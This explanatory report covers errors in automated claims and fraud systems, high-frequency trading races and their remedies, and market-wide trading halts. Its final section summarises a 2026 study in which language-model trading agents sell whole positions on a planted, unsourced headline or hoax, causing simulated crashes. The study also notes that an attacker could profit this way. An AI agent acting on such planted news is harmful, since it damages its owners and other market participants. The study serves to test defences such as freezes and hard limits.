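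One of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case in August 2026. Later that month, in a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked for a schedule that would have the plaintiffs file their request to proceed as a class action by 29 October 2026, with the last written arguments on it in March 2027. By the time of that filing, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the California court had not yet decided whether PxDx broke the law. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

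### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's error is much better established. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to look for people who had collected benefits they weren't entitled to. According to the trade magazine Government Technology, the system ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and decided cases going back to 2007. Some of the people accused faced penalties of four times the disputed amount, garnished wages and seized tax refunds.

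Michigan's two commonly cited error rates cover different groups, people who appealed and cases the computer had decided. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) recounts that the state's auditor reported in February 2016 that fraud findings had survived only 8% of appeals, an error rate of 92%. The better-known 93% comes from a later review of computer-decided cases, and the state made that review public in December 2016. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) notes that it covered some of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged. As with insurance denials, the rate among appeals would normally overstate the rate for all cases. In Michigan the two were almost equal, which suggests that most of the people who never appealed were innocent too.

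The agency then reviewed another 28,000 findings in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had checked 14,454 and reversed 47.5% of them, according to its progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Findings with some staff involvement had a much lower error rate than those with none, though the cases may have differed in other ways.

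In 72% of those reversals, the agency's original mistake was to spread a person's wages for a quarter evenly over its 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining eight, would seem to have earned $500 every week and so to have been working while claiming to be unemployed. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging. The agency reversed these cases unless the employer could supply weekly figures, so a reversal sometimes meant only that the evidence for fraud was missing.

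Estimates of the total number of false accusations vary. The agency acknowledged about 20,000 from the period without human backup. If its 47.5% reversal rate held for all 28,000 other cases, they would add about 13,000. Bridge Michigan, a news site, puts the total at 40,000 people.

In August 2017 the agency announced that it was refunding more than $20.8 million (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). The state agreed to broad reforms that year. In the fall of 2022, seven years after the automatic decisions ended, it settled a class action brought by the people it had accused of fraud.

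### How long each error stayed hidden

| | Knight | PxDx | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore the cost | Knight | Patients and providers | People claiming benefits |
| How it came to light | Staff saw positions growing | Leaked records and former staff | Appeals, audits and a case review |
| How long it took | Minutes to notice, 45 minutes to stop | More than ten years to reach the public | 22 months to stop, over three years to measure |
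| What could be undone | Knight got out of its positions at a loss | Single denials, if someone resubmits or appeals | Money refunded, years later |

(The PxDx column describes denials that may or may not have been wrong.)

The difference in speed depends mostly on who loses money. Knight's error appeared in its own accounts, at market prices, within minutes. When an insurer wrongly denies a claim, its accounts show lower spending, as they would for a correct denial. An insurer that paid too many claims by mistake would have a much stronger reason to look for the fault.

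A low appeal rate also makes a high error rate look low to a manager who tracks only the percentage of denials reversed. Suppose half of Cigna's expected 17,800 nerve-test denials a year had been wrong, and patients had appealed 5% of the wrong denials and 5% of the right ones, for a total of 890 appeals. Even if every appeal of a wrong denial had succeeded, Cigna would have reversed 445 denials, or 2.5% of the 17,800.

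Patients have trouble spotting a pattern because each sees only a few decisions. Three of the six people who sued Cigna over PxDx turned out never to have had a claim go through it. Another plaintiff received a denial letter that mentioned PxDx in February 2018, but says he didn't learn that Cigna was using it on patients' claims until ProPublica's article five years later. Ordinary configuration errors can also last for years. InsuranceNewsNet's *Virginia SCC orders two big health insurers to reimburse hundreds* describes a wrongly configured system at the insurer Anthem that affected claims from 2021 to 2024. State investigators apparently found the problem through one customer's complaint.

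### What software on the other side would change

A provider's billing software processes far more claims decisions than any patient receives. If it handled claims for hundreds of practices, it could detect within days that an insurer had begun denying the same test for the same reason across all of them. In Michigan, a program that helped people respond to fraud accusations could have found the averaging rule after comparing a few dozen cases. None of the three episodes tests this, but it is the best argument that an automated opponent would end mass errors sooner.

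The same software could also weaken the insurer's check. Cigna says that more than 200 diagnosis codes justify a vitamin D test and that it automatically pays a denied claim when the provider resubmits it with a suitable code. This lets a doctor who left out the right diagnosis correct the mistake. But software could also identify which codes get paid and suggest one that the patient's record barely supports. Cigna would then have a reason to demand the record, which would make a simple check much more work for both sides.

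Appeals could also arrive faster than doctors can review them. At the 5% rate Cigna expected, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals. If software appealed every denial and a doctor spent ten minutes on each appeal, the reviews would take 50,000 hours, compared with about 100 hours for the original denials. That is two months of full-time work for roughly 145 doctors. An insurer could have software decide the appeals instead, but software that applied the same rule as before would repeat the same errors.

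Michigan's appeals system was overwhelmed even without claimants automating their appeals. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. The automatic fraud findings continued for another four months. Many people couldn't appeal in time because the agency hadn't notified them properly, according to a second audit that Open Minds cites. Software could have helped them meet the deadlines, but it would also have made the queue longer.

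More appeals would end an error sooner only if someone at the insurer or agency sorted them by cause and had the authority to switch off the faulty rule. Knight's 97 emails correctly described the fault before the market opened, but the people who received them had no instructions to act on them.

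## The race for trading speed

In the race for trading speed, every program works as its owner intends, unlike the faulty one that caused Knight's losses until staff got control of it. Firms spend heavily to react slightly sooner than their rivals, the rivals match them, and nobody stays ahead for long. Economists call this an arms race because only relative speed counts, so the spending mostly cancels out. This kind of escalation raises costs year after year without a crash to draw attention to it.

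### A trade against a stale price

The firms compete for latency arbitrage, which means profiting from an out-of-date price before the trader who posted it can change it. Suppose the S&P 500 stands at 1,100 points. The fund SPY trades at about a tenth of that, and a market maker is offering 5,000 SPY shares at $110.01. The E-mini future in Chicago then jumps one point. SPY is now worth about $110.10, but the old offer is still in a New Jersey exchange's order book.

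The market maker's program sends a message to cancel the offer. At almost the same moment, programs at several other firms send orders to buy at $110.01. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buy order arrives before the cancellation, its sender gains nine cents a share, or $450, and can lock in the profit by selling ten E-minis. The market maker loses the same amount. Traders call this sniping. The winner has no private information, because every firm in the race saw the same price change in Chicago.

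### Why competition doesn't end the race

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race for speed on the design of exchanges. An exchange that handles messages one by one has to put one firm first, even if all firms see the news at the same instant and own identical equipment. With *N* equally fast firms, one tries to cancel its stale quote while the other *N* − 1 try to trade against it. The owner of the quote loses (*N* − 1)/*N* of the time, or nine times in ten with ten firms.

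One might expect competition to shrink the prize until it was no longer worth chasing. A simplified version of their model, in which every price jump has the same size, shows why it doesn't. Let *q* be the number of investors' orders per minute, *k* the number of price jumps per minute, and *d* the size of a jump. Let *h* be half the spread (the gap between the market maker's buying and selling prices), which is what the market maker earns on each share an investor trades. A successful sniper gains *d* − *h* per share. If each order is for one share, the firms earn the following amounts per minute:

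Quoting firm: *qh* − *k*(*d* − *h*)(*N* − 1)/*N*

Each sniper: *k*(*d* − *h*)/*N*

Any firm can switch roles. If quoting paid better, a sniper would start quoting at a slightly narrower spread, so in the long run the two amounts must be equal. That gives

*qh* = *k*(*d* − *h*)

The number of firms no longer appears in the equation. Suppose investors send nine orders a minute for 100 shares each, and the price jumps by ten cents once a minute. Then *h* is one cent. Investors pay $9 a minute through the spread, and the prize for winning the race is also $9 a minute. The prize is the same whether two firms or 20 compete for it, so adding firms only reduces each firm's portion.

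The same numbers show why firms keep buying faster equipment. With two firms and equipment that costs the equivalent of $2 a minute, each firm earns $4.50 if neither buys it. If only one buys it, that firm wins every race and earns $7 after costs, while the other earns nothing. If both buy it, neither is faster and each earns $2.50. Each firm earns more by buying, whatever the other does, yet both would earn more if neither bought. Parties to a dispute can face the same choice when the outcome depends on who spends more on arguing it.

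New firms would also join as long as they could cover their costs. Four fast firms would earn $2.25 each before paying for equipment, and a fifth would push everyone's earnings below the $2 that the equipment costs. With four firms, $8 of the $9 that investors pay every minute goes to equipment that doesn't change the firms' odds of winning.

Budish and colleagues looked for this pattern in E-mini and SPY prices from 2005 to 2011. The median opportunity to profit from a gap between the two prices lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The median profit per opportunity barely changed, at around 0.08 index points, or $4 per E-mini contract. As the model predicts, competition had shortened the opportunities without making them less profitable. They estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

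Firms spent large sums to save those milliseconds. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) describes a private cable that cost $300 million. It opened in 2010 and ran in a nearly straight line between Chicago and the New York area, which cut the round trip from about 16 milliseconds to 13. Faster microwave links soon made it outdated.

Arbitrage is useful, and an interruption in it may have deepened the Flash Crash. But investors seem to gain little when two prices come back into line after seven milliseconds instead of 97.

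### Counting the losers

A single trade between two products can't show how much the race costs overall. Researchers struggle to measure the total because ordinary market data record only messages that change the order book. The data include the order that hit a stale price but not the orders that arrived too late, so a race looks like any other trade.

*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measures races between high-speed traders using every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest British stocks over nine weeks in the fall of 2015. Aquilina and O'Neill worked at Britain's financial regulator, and the team used a legal power to obtain the messages. The messages included failed attempts to buy or sell at a stale price and failed attempts to cancel a stale quote. The researchers counted a race when several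 firms tried to trade on or cancel the same quote at nearly the same time and some failed. They estimated what winning was worth by comparing the price in the race with the market price shortly afterwards.

For the 100 largest stocks, they found an average of 537 races per stock per day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was five to ten millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the first loser's but was processed first because of random variation in the exchange's computers. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these stocks.

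The average race was worth only about £2, so all the races in one stock were worth little more than £1,000 a day. About a fifth of races showed a loss one second later. Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses. They did about 80% of the buying and selling against quotes in races, but posted only 42% of the quotes that traded. Much of the money therefore moved from other market participants to these six firms.

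The profits from the races amounted to a tax of 0.53 basis points on all trading outside them, or about 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. The spread that traders actually paid averaged just over three basis points. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that trading would be 17% cheaper without latency arbitrage, and that the profits from it are worth around $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

The count of races is solid evidence. The $5 billion estimate is much less certain because it extends nine weeks of data from one exchange to the whole world, though it also leaves out futures, bonds and currencies. The 17% figure comes from a formula and assumes that nothing else would change if the races stopped.

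### What automation made cheaper

Defenders of fast trading can point to a long fall in trading costs. In the best-known study, Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld examined the New York Stock Exchange's switch from manual to automated quotes in 2003 and found that the resulting increase in automated trading made trading cheaper (cited in Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013, *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*). Aquilina and colleagues agree that automation has brought clear improvements on the whole, but add that most of the fall in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were racing over microseconds.

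*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) summarizes the mixed effects of later changes in speed. When a Swedish exchange let market makers place faster connections beside its computers, the spreads that traders paid fell by 2.0%. A faster system in Japan cut them by 10%. But in the United States, spreads also fell, by 2.6%, when rain disrupted the links that some firms used for latency arbitrage.

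These findings are compatible because a market maker that can update its quotes quickly runs less risk and can offer better prices, while a faster sniper makes quoting riskier. The early savings from automation are therefore not a reason for the latest round of spending, nor is the $5 billion estimate a reason to return to floor trading.

### Auctions instead of a queue

Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at once at a single price. A firm that is a tenth of a millisecond faster than its rivals would benefit only if news arrived in the last tenth of a millisecond before an auction. With ten auctions a second, that would happen with one piece of news in a thousand.

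The auction also makes firms compete on price. In the SPY example, suppose the market maker fails to cancel its offer to sell 5,000 shares at $110.01, and five firms each want to buy all of them. None can win by arriving first, so they outbid one another until the price reaches about $110.10. The market maker sells at that price and loses almost nothing. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues suggested that batching would lead market makers to post more orders, which would make small flash crashes less likely.

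The closest real test was a change in the opposite direction, when the Taiwan Stock Exchange replaced auctions held about every five seconds with continuous trading on 23 March 2020. According to the Taipei Times (2020), the exchange expected the change to make trading more efficient and give traders more information before they traded.

Indriawan and colleagues compared 100 large Taiwanese stocks with similar Korean ones, and left February, March and April out of their main comparison, to help separate the effects of the switch from those of the pandemic. Market makers' losses to price moves just after a trade rose by 36.4%, as the theory predicts. The rest of the spread, which covers market makers' other costs and their profit, fell by 10.9%. On balance, the spread that traders paid rose by 5.1%. In less actively traded stocks, the two effects cancelled out. They found no clear gain in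 the accuracy of prices, although trading no longer paused for five seconds at a time.

Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion. The firm, a large trading company with a business interest in continuous markets, compared Taiwan with Hong Kong and found that the number of shares on offer at the five best prices rose from about 600,000 to 1.3 million. It also reports that trading volume grew by an additional 15%. That figure is the difference between a 95% rise in Taiwan and an 80% rise in Hong Kong, so the increase relative to Hong Kong was about 8%.

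Some of the disagreement comes from what each side measured. Citadel Securities found gains in depth beyond the best price, while Indriawan and colleagues found slightly fewer shares at the best price itself. Indriawan and colleagues have the stronger evidence on spreads because they estimated the spread from the orders left over after each auction. Citadel Securities inferred it from how much prices moved over two minutes, which can change for many other reasons.

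Even on the less favorable reading, traders lost far less from the switch than the 17% that Aquilina and colleagues estimate they could save if latency arbitrage ended. But Taiwan's auctions lasted about 50 times as long as those Budish and colleagues propose, so market makers had to hold unwanted shares for longer. Taiwan's results therefore can't show how much traders would save with shorter auctions.

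Exchanges have little reason to run the experiment. They earn money from trading volume, and the races generate a good part of it. In Taiwan, volume rose after the auctions ended. As of late 2021, only one American exchange operator, Cboe, had permission to hold such auctions, and it planned to run them alongside continuous trading on one of its smaller exchanges.

### Speed bumps

A smaller change is to delay some messages by a few milliseconds. The same fixed delay for everyone usually wouldn't change which message arrives first, so most designs favor one side. In September 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began holding incoming orders for a random one to three milliseconds, but exempted large orders that only post a new quote. The delay gave market makers time to cancel a stale price before a sniper's order reached it.

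The delay on Alpha also let fast market makers avoid trading with other customers, such as large investors. A large investor often sends parts of an order to several exchanges at once. A fast market maker can see the first parts trade elsewhere and withdraw its quote on Alpha before the last part gets through the delay. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that the change raised the profits of fast market makers on Alpha at the expense of other market makers and the market as a whole.

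Anderson, Andrews and colleagues (2018) disagree in *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*. They worked for the Canadian regulator and the central bank, and had records that identified individual trading desks. They found no material change in trading costs across the Canadian market, and the average trade was about 5% larger. Alpha changed its fees and minimum order size on the same day it introduced the delay, so neither team could isolate the delay's effect. Alpha has since replaced the random delay with a fixed one-millisecond delay, according to TSX (2023).

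American regulators did not approve a proposal from the Chicago Stock Exchange to delay only the orders that trade against existing quotes. The research firm Greenwich Associates believes the main reason was that the plan discriminated against one group of traders.

### Charging for messages

In 2012 Canada, Italy and Norway each began charging traders for sending too many messages. These charges are the nearest parallel in trading to a fee for every appeal or arbitration case. Malinova and colleagues studied the Canadian charge, Friederich and Payne (2015) studied the Italian one in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, and Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018) studied the Norwegian one in *Throttling hyperactive robots*.

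| | Canada | Italy | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 April | 2 April | 1 September |
| Charge | About $0.00022 per message | €0.01 to €0.025 per order beyond 100 for each trade, up to €1,000 a day | 0.05 kroner per message beyond 70 for each trade |
| Main exemptions | Some registered market makers | None | Orders left unchanged for over a second; changes that improve an order's price or size |
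| Messages | Down about 30% | From 30–200 orders per trade to 10 or fewer | Down among the heaviest senders |
| Trading costs | Spreads up 9% | Spreads unchanged; 20% to 30% fewer shares on offer; trades moved prices about 45% more | No measurable harm |

The charges in Canada and Italy sharply reduced messages but made trading more expensive. A market maker has to cancel and replace its quotes whenever the price changes, so it sends many messages for every trade. A sniper sends far fewer, and many of them lead to trades. Malinova and colleagues found that 94 of 3,516 trading accounts sent about 82% of all messages and did 74% of their trading through quotes they had posted. The charge therefore fell mainly on firms that needed messages to protect themselves from sniping. These firms then updated their quotes less often, left more stale prices in the book, and presumably widened their spreads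 to cover the risk.

In Canada the harm also reached small investors, through the limit orders they had left in the book. These orders made up nearly half of their trading, and their returns on them fell. They paid no more when they bought or sold at the posted price. Large institutions paid wider spreads, but their overall returns for the day didn't change. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) is more favorable to the charge. It found that high-frequency traders sent 20% fewer messages and that spreads also widened, but that big institutional orders moved prices less than before.

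The charges were tiny. One of the 94 busy Canadian accounts sent about 250,000 messages on an average day, which would have cost $55. Malinova and colleagues think traders reacted so strongly because they couldn't know the rate in advance. The regulator divided its costs among all messages after the month ended, so a trader who kept sending while others stopped might have faced a large bill.

In Italy only about seven firms regularly exceeded the limit, and the charge raised almost no money once it began. Friederich and Payne suspect that those firms feared stricter rules if they ignored the charge. Both cases are therefore poor guides to how high a charge has to be, because traders were responding to uncertainty or to the regulator's possible reaction as well as to the charge itself.

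Friederich and Payne compared 51 Italian stocks with 51 similar ones elsewhere in the eurozone, for two months before and after the change. They found that trading had not simply moved to exchanges without the charge, and that total turnover across all the exchanges fell by nearly 10%. Capelle-Blancard (2017), in *Curbing the growth of stock trading?*, studied Italy from 2011 to 2013 and concluded that the charge had no meaningful impact. Friederich and Payne's matched comparison is good evidence of harm in the first two months, but it can't show whether the harm lasted.

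Oslo's exchange tried to spare useful quotes by mainly counting orders that traders cancelled or made worse within a second. When the price moves and a market maker shifts both its buying and selling quotes, one of the two changes improves on the old price and so doesn't count. Jørgensen and colleagues credit this design for the lack of side effects.

They may be right, but the Oslo charge also changed much less. The average number of orders per trade had already fallen from 24.4 in the fall of 2011 to 17.3 in the spring of 2012, before the exchange announced the charge. In the fall of 2012 it was 16.7, and the drop from the spring was small enough that it could be due to chance. The heaviest senders did cut back, and in the largest stocks the ratio fell from 27.8 to 20.3, so the charge probably had some effect. The Oslo results do not show that an exchange can remove 30% of messages without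 making trading more expensive.

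## Trading halts from 2015 to 2020 and a 2026 test with language-model agents

Batch auctions, speed bumps and message charges affect trading every day, but a trading halt, or circuit breaker, takes effect only when prices move sharply, and then it stops trading for everyone. American exchanges halted trading on a large scale in August 2015 and March 2020. China introduced its own circuit breaker in January 2016 and dropped it within a week. In 2026 two researchers simulated how the American rules would work with AI agents, here meaning programs that trade on the decisions of a large language model.

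### Two kinds of halt

The U.S. stock market halts all trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes when it falls 13%. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither can start at or after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day. These thresholds date from 2012, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which a panel of exchanges and trading firms wrote at the SEC's request.

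Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) covers individual stocks and funds, and replaced the trial pauses of 2010. Under the LULD Plan, exchanges average a stock's price over the previous five minutes and reject trades too far above or below that average. The band is 5% either side of the average for large companies and 10% for most smaller ones, with wider bands for very cheap shares and, for many stocks, near the close. A large company's stock with an average price of $25 can therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading for five minutes, and can extend the pause by another five.

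The market-wide halt uses the same reference all day, yesterday's close, whereas the LULD reference follows the price.

### The morning of 24 August 2015

On Monday, 24 August 2015, the fund SPY opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35. Five minutes later it was back above its opening price. At their lowest point, the shares SPY held had lost 8% at real-time prices, more than enough to trigger a market-wide halt. But the official S&P 500 index fell only 5.2%, so the halt never started.

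According to the SEC staff's summary, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the gap arose because the company that calculates the index generally took each stock's price only from the exchange that lists it. The New York Stock Exchange opens trading partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened trading in only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it lists. For the others, the index still used Friday's closing prices.

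LULD pauses did start. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 of them, including 1,058 in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares. When many of a fund's holdings haven't opened or are paused, arbitrageurs can't be sure what the fund is worth or easily sell the holdings to hedge buying it, so they may stop keeping its price in line. This is the usual explanation of why some funds fell much further than the shares they owned.

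It can't be the whole explanation. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, points to the fund QQQ, which holds no stocks listed in New York. Nasdaq opened all of its stocks on time that morning, yet QQQ traded at as large a discount as a comparable S&P 500 fund. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no pause. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the funds' pauses to a jump in trading volume and a simultaneous withdrawal of orders. They also found that funds that closely followed the S&P 500 were more likely to pause, perhaps because investors in a hurry to sell the whole market sold those funds. In the opening minutes, the orders waiting near the market price for exchange-traded products were down more than 90% from ordinary mornings.

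About 60% of the pauses came while prices were rising, so they slowed the recovery. ICI, the fund industry's trade group, argued that the pauses worked but that exchanges had no common way of restarting trading. NYSE Arca reopened each fund with an auction and required the auction price to be within a fixed range of the last trade. With a 10% range, a fund worth $100 that had last traded at $70 could reopen no higher than $77, and its next jump toward $100 could trigger another pause. The SEC found these rules partly responsible for the day's trouble, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says*.

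### China's four days and the magnet effect

China's market-wide circuit breaker took effect on 4 January 2016. It paused trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved 5% and closed the market for the day if it moved 7%. The market hit both thresholds that day and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening. The authorities suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilize the market, delayed price adjustment and increased volatility.

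Many economists blame a magnet effect, in which investors who fear being locked in by a halt sell early. Their sales push the price toward the threshold, which makes a halt more likely and gives other investors a reason to sell too. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares have the most to fear, because their losses can grow during a halt while they cannot sell.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled this effect mathematically by comparing a market that has a breaker with an otherwise identical one that doesn't, as MIT Sloan explains. With the breaker, share prices were generally lower even before a halt. As the price neared the threshold, volatility rose drastically, trading surged and large falls became more likely. In an earlier draft, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) concluded that having a breaker makes the price more likely to reach the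 trigger. The 2024 paper also reports market data that fit the model's predictions.

According to the abstract of a working version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), circuit breakers can leave investors better or worse off depending on why they trade. A halt takes away something useful if investors trade mainly to share risk, but it can protect them from their own mistakes if irrational speculation drives most of the trading.

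*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) also offers indirect evidence of a magnet. It looked at stocks that hit their daily limit on price rises during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull of that limit grew sixfold as the market index came within 3% of a market-wide halt. But the study used only a small group of stocks, and they were rising while the rest of the market fell.

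### Four halts in March 2020

The American market-wide halt stopped trading four times in eight trading days as the coronavirus spread.

| March 2020 | Fell 7% at | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Exchanges halted more than 9,000 stocks and funds in good time, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The weakest part of the process was the halt in stock index futures, which staff at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had to impose by hand when they heard about each breach on a telephone conference line. That took about a minute, during which traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts.

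The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm. It wrote that volatility after the halts settled near January's level, but its charts support that mainly for exchange-traded products. Volatility in the market as a whole settled near the level of the surrounding weeks, which were very turbulent. Volatility also tends to subside after a spike, so the report can't show how much the halts contributed. Hui Chen of MIT asked whether it was necessary to stop the market so often during a major economic shock.

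The panel also rejected the idea of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On 11 March the index fell 6.1% without reaching 7%, and on 16 March it fell 12.2% without reaching 13%. These two days are weak evidence, because a magnet effect would make a halt more likely, not certain. The index had fallen by at least 6% on only five days since LULD began, and on four of them it reached 7%.

WFE, a trade group for stock exchanges, has better evidence because it studied what traders did. It found that just before the March halts, traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading rather than rush to sell. However, WFE's members run the halts and so have an interest in the result, and WFE had only a second of trading to study on 16 March.

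The Chinese and American results may both be right, because the pull of a threshold presumably depends on how much a trader stands to lose by being locked in. In China, the market closed for the day if it fell two more percentage points after the first halt. In America, investors near the 7% threshold expected a halt of only 15 minutes, and the second threshold was six points further away.

### Fifteen trading agents without an emergency stop

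These breakers were designed for markets in which people and conventional programs trade. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined what language-model agents might add. From 127 research papers, they selected the 15 that described a distinct trading system in enough detail to assess. They rated each design on how it handles a crash and how well it resists manipulation.

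None of the 15 papers described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model. None described a design that both recorded where its news came from and required a second source. Seven of the papers had released code, but none of the releases had a position limit or stop-loss enforced outside the language model. The code for one design, QuantAgent, lacked the risk-control agent that its paper describes.

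The market access rule, which Knight broke, requires brokers to have controls. Those controls wouldn't fill this gap, because they would normally allow an order to sell 300 shares that the customer owns.

The ratings cover published designs, not commercial products. The released code cannot send orders to a broker, so anyone who wants to trade with it has to add that part and could add limits too. Slowness is harder to fix, since TradingAgents, the most popular design, takes more than four minutes to decide even in its fastest setting.

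### How three models reacted to news

Wang and Saxena then tested three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received 108 market descriptions, three times each, and had to buy, sell or hold. The descriptions differed in the stock, its price change over the last five minutes and whether the model's 300 shares were already losing money. Half included one unsourced headline saying that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

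DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they read the headline, and Luna sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. Without the headline, their behavior differed much more. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% and its shares were already 3% below their purchase price. Gemini often bought more after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if its shares were losing money.

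The test also included four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold all their shares in response to a fake press release that had cut the technology company Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion within 16 minutes in 2000. But Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 answers about a false 2013 tweet about the president from a hacked Associated Press account and a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, usually because the news was unconfirmed.

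Gemini sold in response to the 2013 tweet in 96% of cases when the text said "the President", but in only 28% when it named Barack Obama, as the original did. When Gemini did not sell in response to the original wording, most of its replies mentioned the hack or called the tweet a hoax. It had probably learned of the event from its training data, which would not help it with a new hoax.

### One headline and 400 agents

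The simulation covers one hour of trading in a single stock worth $100. "Value traders" know what the stock is worth and buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. Each agent holds 300 shares and decides whether to trade every four minutes, at its own point in the cycle. It buys or sells as often as the real model did in similar conditions, and when it sells, it sells all its shares in one order.

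Some arithmetic shows what makes this market crash. If other traders sell *s* shares a second, the price *P* settles where the value traders buy just as many:

80 × (100 − *P*) = *s*

100 − *P* = *s* / 80

The size of the fall therefore depends on how quickly traders sell, not directly on how many shares they sell. The table compares this formula with the average deepest fall in the simulation.

| Seller | Shares | Time | Shares per second | Fall by the formula | Fall in the simulation |
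|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary selling program | 120,000 | 10 minutes | 200 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Selling program that causes a 2010-sized crash | 220,000 | 5 minutes | 733 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents after the headline | 112,000 | 4 minutes | 467 | 5.8% | 9.6% |

(The agents hold 120,000 shares, but the headline reaches only 14 out of 15 of them.)

The agents do more damage than the formula predicts, presumably because their orders arrive in uneven bunches. The simulated price also becomes up to five times as sensitive to orders when it is volatile.

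Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall to at least 5% below the stock's true value. After the fake headline, the market crashed in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% with 200 and every run with 400. It also crashed in every run with 400 agents using either of the other two models. The price recovered within minutes as value traders bought, but the agents' owners ended up 5.2% worse off than if they had held their shares. Someone who had bet on a fall before posting the headline would have made money without hacking any agents.

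Some agents made crashes worse without any headline. When the 2010-sized selling program pushed the price down 9.2%, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall to 17.3%. The drop put their shares at a loss, which made them more likely to sell, and their selling pushed the price lower. Gemini agents deepened the fall to 10.8%, while Luna agents, which ignored price changes, added nothing. When DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the fall reached 35.9%.

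### Which controls worked

Wang and Saxena tested a version of the LULD pause and three controls that the published designs lack. An automatic freeze blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute price fall, without input from the language model. Hard limits cap each agent's position and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. A corroboration rule prevents agents from acting on a headline until a second source confirms it.

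| 400 DeepSeek agents | Fake headline | Ordinary selling program | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| LULD pause only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Corroboration only | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

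(Each figure is the average deepest fall in price.)

With both the freeze and the hard limits, the agents no longer caused or deepened a crash. Corroboration worked perfectly against the fake headline because the simulation was set up so that it never failed. When it failed for half of the agents, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs. Corroboration also couldn't help when the agents were reacting to prices.

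The LULD pause did not start in any of 300 headline runs, because the agents' orders arrived over about four minutes and the five-minute average fell along with the price. If a stock drops steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes, the average of the last five minutes is $96.80. The edge of the band is 5% below that, at $91.96, so the stock loses 8% without touching it. If the stock lost the same 8% in one minute, the average would still be $99.20, and the price would hit the band at about $94.

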